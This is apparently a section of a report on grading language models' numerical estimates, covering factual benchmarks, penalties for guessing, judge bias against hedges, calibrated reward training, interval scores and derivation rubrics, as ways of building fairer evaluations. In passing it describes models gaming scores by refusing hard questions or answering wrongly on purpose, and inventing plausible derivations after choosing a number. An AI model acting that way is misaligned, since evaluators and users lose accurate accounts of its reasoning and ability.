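Models may not read round numbers the way people do. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, compared people with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People were slightly more inclined to read sharp numbers, such as $51, as exact than round ones, while the models were much more inclined to read round numbers as exact. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to tell a model grader how much rounding to allow.

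### How factual benchmarks grade a range

Benchmarks need rules for answers that are vague but true. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has a model grade each answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A hedged answer still counts as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. To be correct, a number must match the reference to its last significant figure. In one example from the grading instructions, the reference is 120,000 citations, and the answer "more than 50k" counts as "not attempted" because it neither confirms nor contradicts that figure.

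SimpleQA asks only questions with a single indisputable answer, so it would not include the coffee question. But suppose a grader applied its rules to the six specimens, with 2.9 billion as the reference:

| Specimen | Probable grade |
|---|---|
| A: "Hard to say, probably billions" | not attempted |
| B: "Between 1 and 3 billion" | not attempted |
| C: "2.25 billion" | incorrect |
| D: about 2.9 billion, 90% interval of 2 to 4 billion | correct |
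| E: "2.0 to 2.2 billion" | incorrect |
| F: "Between a hundred million and ten billion" | not attempted |

B gets the same grade as A and F, although it contains far more information about the quantity. D passes because of its point estimate and gets no credit for its interval.

Later tests changed parts of this scheme. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) adds acceptable ranges to its numerical reference answers, so a single number that is close enough can pass, but a model gets no credit for answering with a well-chosen range. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, subtracts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer.

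*Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, reports that many automatic graders reject true answers that are less specific than the reference answer. The researchers wanted a model to become vaguer when it was unsure, so they had to change the grader's instructions. Their method samples many answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, it adds similar ones to form larger sets, then prompts a model to describe each set with a less specific claim. A statistical test on questions with known answers then determines how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

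For example, if a model's answers about the largest US city include New York and Los Angeles, the method might produce "a coastal city". If the model's most common date for Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 to the answer before it adds 2016, because 2019 is closer to 2020. For a quantity, this would turn scattered estimates into a range. Answering less specifically made a model with 7 billion parameters more factual than OpenAI's GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions.

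Jiang and colleagues deliberately used a measure of factuality that does not penalise general answers. On that measure alone, specimen F would pass as easily as specimen B, so a grader that accepts ranges must also measure how informative they are.

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) does this by listing several acceptable answers for each question, from most to least specific. "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born, but the first is more informative. Under this grading, a method that lets models give a coarser answer when they are unsure raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. For coffee, the list might be "2.9 billion", "about 3 billion" and "a few billion". But a range can have any two bounds, and B's "1 to 3 billion" doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels.

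### Why accuracy-only scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks teach models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero. The model should therefore guess, however small p is.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

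p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

The argument concerns answers that are right or wrong, but it applies especially to estimates. In the earlier example, a model with bell-curve beliefs about coffee had an honest 90% interval of 2.05 to 4.1 billion. If the grader requires the second digit to be right, the point estimate "2.9 billion" has only about a 6.5% chance of being correct. Under accuracy-only grading, it still has a higher expected score than an honest range, which scores zero.

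With a one-point penalty for errors, the expected score of the same point estimate falls to −0.87, so the model should decline to answer. The penalty prevents a bad guess, but the user gets no answer, even though the model can estimate it to within a factor of about 1.4. A fairer test would have to give partial credit for an estimate that close.

### Whether model graders mark down hedges

Graders can also penalize hedging that their instructions permit. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty to answers and had models grade them. All the graders tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers with such phrases, especially those expressing uncertainty. The experiment tested only wording, so it doesn't show how these graders would treat a numerical range.

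Evaluators can check their own grader by giving it the same answer twice, once with "probably" and once without. They should repeat each test before concluding that the hedge changed the verdict, because verdicts can also change for trivial reasons. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks such as detecting unsafe or toxic text. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the instructions, altered between 2% and 9% of verdicts. The researchers had picked borderline items, so the rate may be lower on clear factual answers.

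A similar test for ranges would show a grader the same estimate in three forms, such as "2.9 billion, with a 90% interval of 2 to 4 billion", "2.9 billion" and "2 to 4 billion". If the grader preferred the second answer to the first, that would indicate a bias against stated uncertainty, because the first contains everything in the second and adds an interval.

### How reward models treat uncertainty

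Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can score new ones. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Reward models usually turn preferences into scores with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 90% of people prefer "140–150" to "50–300", the formula gives the narrow range a lead of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points. In the UN example, this agreed with the interval score at the 90% level. But people who rate chatbot answers often don't know the truth, and may then reward a narrow range whether or not it is close.

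Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument by Zhou and colleagues that RLHF makes models overconfident because it penalises expressions of uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on answers with confidence scores attached. The reward models gave higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, regardless of the answers' quality. Training a language model against such a reward model teaches it to claim high confidence even when it is wrong.

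This evidence concerns confidence in whole answers. If reward models treat ranges similarly, they would score E above D because E's range is narrower, but they might also give D credit for its sources and stated confidence level. A direct comparison would have to vary only the width of the range.

### Training on a proper score

Developers can also reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

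reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore has an incentive both to choose the answer most likely to be right and to state its confidence honestly.

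With some proper scores, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward were one point for a correct answer plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores such as the Brier score avoid this problem.

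On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, training on correctness alone left an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. With the combined reward, the gap was 0.03. Accuracy was almost the same, at about 63% with correctness alone and 62% with the combined reward. On other kinds of questions, training on the combined reward also improved calibration, while training on correctness alone made it worse.

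A developer can instead correct the wording after a model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how confident an answer sounds and adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedging phrases that match the adjusted confidence and has another model rewrite the answer with those phrases. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for the adjustment. Models, not people, judged how confident the answers sounded, so the benefit to human readers is uncertain.

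Both methods deal with answers that are right or wrong. To train a model on estimation questions, a developer could use the interval score with its sign reversed. This would avoid the loophole in the logarithmic reward, because the question fixes the quantity and the model can't make the task easier by choosing a wrong answer. But Greenberg's objection to unlimited penalties would still apply. At the 90% level, an interval that misses by three powers of ten loses 60 points, while narrowing an interval so that its upper end is twice its lower end, instead of four times, gains only 0.3. A few extreme misses or errors in the reference answers could therefore dominate the training.

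## How to score a range that comes without a derivation

Specimen B, "between 1 and 3 billion", contains the reference answer of 2.9 billion cups of coffee a day, but it gives no confidence level or derivation. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about its score, because one might judge only the range, another might want to see the working, and a third might ask what the user needed the estimate for.

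### Scoring only the number

The case for ignoring the derivation is that an estimate is useful when it is close to the truth, and adding an explanation doesn't bring it any closer. Exam boards often take this view. Under AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for a school examination in England, a correct answer normally gets full marks if the question didn't ask for working.

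Over many questions, this is a good way to compare models' accuracy, because lucky guesses average out. It is much less informative about a single answer. T5's estimate of the number of people over Europe scored 0.98 although its working made no sense. Users, unlike evaluators, usually have no reference answer, which is why they ask. Without sources or working, they can't tell whether B is a good range.

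The score also has to account for the width of the range. Suppose a grader takes the middle of each range on the log scale and applies the 0-to-1 score for Fermi problems. E gets 0.95, B 0.93 and F 0.85. E scores higher than B even though E's range misses the truth, and F scores well even though its upper bound is a hundred times its lower bound. The interval score avoids both problems.

### Giving credit for a derivation

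In Scotland, by contrast, SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) gives no mark for a correct answer without working, unless a question's instructions make an exception.

*Using math in physics* (Redish, 2020) applies a similar principle to estimates. An estimation question on Redish's exams is usually worth 15 points out of 100, split about equally among six things: the principles behind the calculation, reasonable input values, an explanation of where those values came from, putting the values in the right places, the calculation, and the answer. The answer is worth only about 2.5 points, and Redish accepts anything within a factor of two or more.

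In one of Redish's examples, students estimate the number of blades of grass in a suburban lawn. A student who assumes a million blades per square metre gets no credit. Another student remembers lying on a lawn and pictures about 10 blades along a centimetre of thumb. This student works out that there are 100 blades per square centimetre, or a million per square metre, and gets full credit for the same number.

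Under the Scottish rule, B would get nothing, the same as a wild guess. That seems too harsh for a chatbot, because these rules are meant for teaching. Redish wants students to draw on their own experience and tells them not to look anything up, whereas a chatbot's user would usually prefer a source. A model's written steps also may not show how it reached its number. The better reason to reward a model's derivation is that readers can check and adapt it, for example by replacing 10 grams of coffee per cup with the 14 grams their own mug takes.

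### Scoring by what the user needed

Redish describes a student who found a long queue for free concert tickets. Her friend wanted to go home, but the student estimated that about 150 people were waiting for 400 tickets, so they stayed and got theirs. A range of 100 to 300 people without a derivation would have been enough, because they only needed to know whether there were fewer than 400 people in the queue.

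The same test works for coffee. B is enough for someone who wants to know whether the world drinks more than 500 million cups a day, but F isn't. If the threshold is 1.5 billion, B no longer settles the question, but D does.

Graders rarely know what the user needed. Two graders may imagine different users, and a generous guess can excuse almost any answer. Under AQA's rule, an answer without working usually gets no marks if the question asked for working, so graders can rely on the question's wording instead of guessing. Chatbot evaluators could likewise count a missing derivation against an answer only if the user asked for one or asked how the model reached its answer.

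### How people grade shown work

A question that asks for working may still not require it for full credit. ACER's *PISA Released Items* (2006) includes a question from the international PISA tests that asks students to estimate the area of Antarctica from a map and explain their method. Any answer from 12 to 18 million square kilometres gets full credit, with or without working. A student who measures a rectangle and gets 18.2 million therefore gets only partial credit, while one who writes 18 million with no explanation gets full credit. A student who multiplies 4,000 by 3,500 but drops two zeros also gets partial credit.

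Showing work can also lower a score. In *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices* (2016), Marshman, Maries and colleagues had 43 physics teaching assistants grade two solutions to a problem about whirling a stone on a string. Both solutions reached the correct force of 1,292 newtons. One explained its steps, which revealed two mistakes that cancelled each other out. The other had three lines of working and no explanation. Those lines also appeared in the detailed solution, so the writer of the short one may have made the same mistakes.

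As a quiz answer, the brief solution averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the detailed one 7.1. As homework, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Over 80% of the assistants considered errors in the physics when grading the detailed solution, but only about 30% considered the lack of explanation when grading the brief one. Nine wrote that the brief solution gave enough evidence of the student's thinking, and nine wrote that it didn't.

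In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021), a separate group of 15 assistants was just as divided. Seven gave the detailed solution the higher score, 6 preferred the brief one and 2 scored them equally. They had no rubric, but a rubric alone may not produce agreement. *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (2017) reports that assistants with a rubric favouring explained reasoning didn't apply it as intended to a correct but unexplained answer. As students, many of them had received full marks for such answers.

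If model graders behave like these assistants, training models on a single overall grade will lead them to leave out their working, because a mistake lowers the grade only when the grader can see it.

### Rubrics for models' working

Recent rubrics for models separate the answer from the steps. The template in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) specifies 3 to 10 items, divided into factual criteria for final answers and process criteria for the steps. Each process criterion must be concrete and testable, which rules out vague items such as "uses proper reasoning". *RefGrader* (2025), which grades competition proofs, divides 7 points among the key steps according to their difficulty. Its instructions also include checking how a plausible but wrong approach would score.

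A list of required steps works less well for estimation questions, which can be validly broken down in many ways. A model that multiplied people by cups per person would lose marks under a rubric based on dividing tonnes of coffee by grams per cup. For this reason, when a model had to supply its own facts, Kalyan and colleagues checked only whether its program ran and how close the result was, which is how the Europe estimate got its high score.

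Anyone evaluating estimates needs checks that apply to any decomposition. It is unclear how well graders would agree when applying these checks, so at least two graders should score some of the same answers.

### A scoring procedure

The following procedure combines the three positions. Some of its steps have evidence behind them, and others are matters of judgement.

1. Decide whether the answer commits to bounds. "Between 1 and 3 billion" does, but "probably billions" could mean 1 billion or 900 billion. Where to draw the line is a judgement.
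2. If the bounds have no stated level, ask for a 90% interval in a follow-up and calculate its interval score. Naming the level improved both coverage and interval scores for the two models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested. Keep this score separate from the original answer's score, because the follow-up may prompt new reasoning.
3. If a follow-up isn't possible, score the range at several levels and report where the ranking changes. The interval score is proper at each level, but the choice of levels is a judgement.
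4. Over the whole test, use the coverage of each model's unlabelled ranges to estimate the level they imply. This is a measurement, although it applies only to similar questions.
5. Recompute any derivation and check its inputs. The evidence that models' numbers often disagree with their own working or sources supports this step. How many points each check is worth is a judgement.
6. Report the numeric score and the derivation score side by side. T5's answers show that one can be high while the other is low. Any weighting of the two is a judgement about what users need.

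In the follow-up, the evaluator should set the confidence level, because a model that chooses its own can get a better expected score by choosing a low level. In the earlier example of a model with bell-curve beliefs about coffee, the expected interval score is 0.38 for an honest 90% interval and 0.23 for an honest 50% interval, and lower scores are better.

Some models may still refuse to give bounds. If the evaluator leaves those questions out of the average, a model can improve its score by refusing the hard ones. The evaluator can instead score a refusal as if the model had given a fixed default interval that contains 90% of the test's reference answers. If that interval runs from ten to a trillion, it is 11 powers of ten wide, and a refusal on the coffee question scores 11. Refusing then improves a model's score only when its own interval would have scored worse than the default.

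### The level that unlabelled ranges imply

GPT-5.4's ranges contained the outcome 68% of the time when the prompt named no confidence level. A reader could treat such a range as roughly a 68% interval, at least for similar forecasts. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points either way. With 50 questions, it would be about 13 points, which is too wide to tell a 60% interval from an 80% one.

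Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, may differ from the confidence level the model would attach to those ranges. To estimate that level, an evaluator could ask for intervals at several stated levels on the same questions and compare their widths with those of the unlabelled ranges. Suppose a model's unlabelled ranges are typically 0.35 wide in log10, its 80% intervals 0.30 and its 90% intervals 0.40. The unlabelled ranges then correspond to a level of about 85%. If only 68% of them contain the true value, the model is overconfident. This comparison doesn't work for models that give intervals of much the same width at every level.

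The implied level helps readers interpret a range, but evaluators who rank models should score them all at the same level. Suppose the model behind E always gives such narrow ranges, and only 30% of them contain the truth. Scoring E at a level of 30% would reward the model's overconfidence, because the interval score would multiply a miss by only 2.9 and E would score 0.38, better than B's 0.48.

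### Four checks on a derivation

For the derivation score, an evaluator could give one point for each of four checks:

- Structure: with correct input values, does the decomposition come within a factor of two of the reference answer?
- Inputs: does each input have a source or a stated reason, and is its value right?
- Arithmetic: do the inputs give the stated number?
- Margin: do the bounds follow from the uncertainty in the inputs?

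These adapt Redish's list by leaving out the answer, which already has its own score, and adding the margin. An input from statistics should match them apart from rounding, while an input the model has to guess can be off by up to a factor of two.

The arithmetic and margin points should count only if the structure is sound. Otherwise a model could earn a point for correctly multiplying irrelevant numbers. AQA's scheme similarly gives accuracy marks only when they follow from a correct method. It also gives "follow through" marks for correct working after an earlier mistake, so an answer doesn't lose all its marks because of one bad input.

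T5's jelly-bean estimate gets 2 of the 4 points because its structure and arithmetic are sound. T5's estimate of the people over Europe gets none because it fails the structure check. The two estimates rank in the opposite order on their numeric scores.

In their calculator experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič had the model write its factors as plain numbers joined by multiplication and division signs, a format that suits the arithmetic check. They warned models in the prompt that the most common failure is a missing or extra factor of ten. Recomputing the product catches that error when it occurs in the multiplication.

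### The six specimens

The table shows the scores before any follow-up. The error is the distance in log10 from 2.9 billion to the point estimate, or to the middle of the range if there is no point estimate. Lower is better for the error and interval scores, and higher is better for the derivation score.

| Specimen | Error | Interval score at 50% | Interval score at 68% | Interval score at 90% | Derivation points |
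|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Hard to say, probably billions" | no number | no bounds | no bounds | no bounds | 0 of 4 |
| B: 1 to 3 billion | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 of 4 |
| C: 2.25 billion | 0.11 | no bounds | no bounds | no bounds | 0 of 4 |
| D: 2.9 billion, 90% interval of 2 to 4 billion | 0.00 | not its level | not its level | 0.30 | 4 of 4 |
| E: 2.0 to 2.2 billion | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 2.44 | 2 of 4 |
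| F: 0.1 to 10 billion | 0.46 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 of 4 |

A can't get a numeric score until a follow-up produces bounds. C has a small error but also needs a follow-up. If C then gave a 90% interval of 1.6 to 3.2 billion, that interval would score 0.30, the same as D's interval.

B gets a good numeric score because its range is fairly narrow and contains the reference answer. It gets no derivation points because it gives no inputs or steps to check. A user can still rely on B if the model's ranges have a good record on similar questions, but they can't adapt it to a larger cup or a newer consumption figure.

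D gets all four points. It omits the correction for roasting, but that changes the estimate by only 19%, and the structure check allows errors of up to a factor of two. An evaluator who wants more precise derivations would need a stricter check.

E passes on structure and arithmetic but loses the input point for its outdated consumption figure and the margin point for its unjustified 5% margin. Among the unlabelled ranges, E ranks first if the level is below about 45%, second behind B up to about 88%, and last above that. F scores badly at every level because it is so wide.

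### Long answers and decorative derivations

Graders may favour a long answer because it looks thorough. To reduce this risk, someone can first extract the inputs, formula, sources and result, and show the grader only those. "28,800 tonnes a day divided by 10 grams a cup", with a source for each number, then gets the same score as a page of prose containing the same calculation. Adding steps doesn't raise the score either, because the four checks apply to the derivation as a whole. For example, a model gets no extra points for replacing "10 grams" with 180 millilitres times 55 grams per litre.

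A model could also choose its number first and then invent a derivation that leads to it. The structure and input checks catch nonsense such as "stations in Europe", but they miss a convenient, plausible value for an uncertain input, like the one Claude Opus 4.6 picked for giraffe spots. The margin check helps a little, because a model that gives a range of 7 to 14 grams per cup has to give wide bounds.

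Because the checks only add points, a flawed derivation never scores lower than no derivation. Under SQA's guidance, candidates likewise gain marks for what they demonstrate and don't lose marks for errors. Scoring this way removes the incentive that the teaching assistants' grades created to hide work. The drawback is that a misleading derivation doesn't lower the model's score, even though it may persuade readers. An evaluator who worries about this could also report the share of derivations that contain a false input.

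### Wide ranges and wrong reference answers

The interval score penalizes playing safe with a wide range like F, whose penalty on the coffee question is more than four times B's. But a model that knows very little should give a wide range. The follow-up helps to tell the two cases apart, because a model that was playing safe can give much narrower 90% intervals that still contain the truth about 90% of the time.

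The reference answer can also be wrong, or answer a slightly different question. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that the facts and estimates in their own set are "not always fully accurate". For coffee, the size of the cup alone can reverse the ranking. These are the interval scores at the 90% level for three reference answers:

| Specimen | Small cup, 3.2 billion | Reference cup, 2.9 billion | Large cup, 1.6 billion |
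|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.24 |
| E | 3.30 | 2.44 | 1.98 |
| F | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the large cup, D drops from first place to last, although its derivation hasn't changed. An evaluator can prevent this by defining the cup in the question. When the reference answer is uncertain, the evaluator can recalculate the scores with other defensible values. If two models then change places, the evaluator can't tell from the test which one is better.
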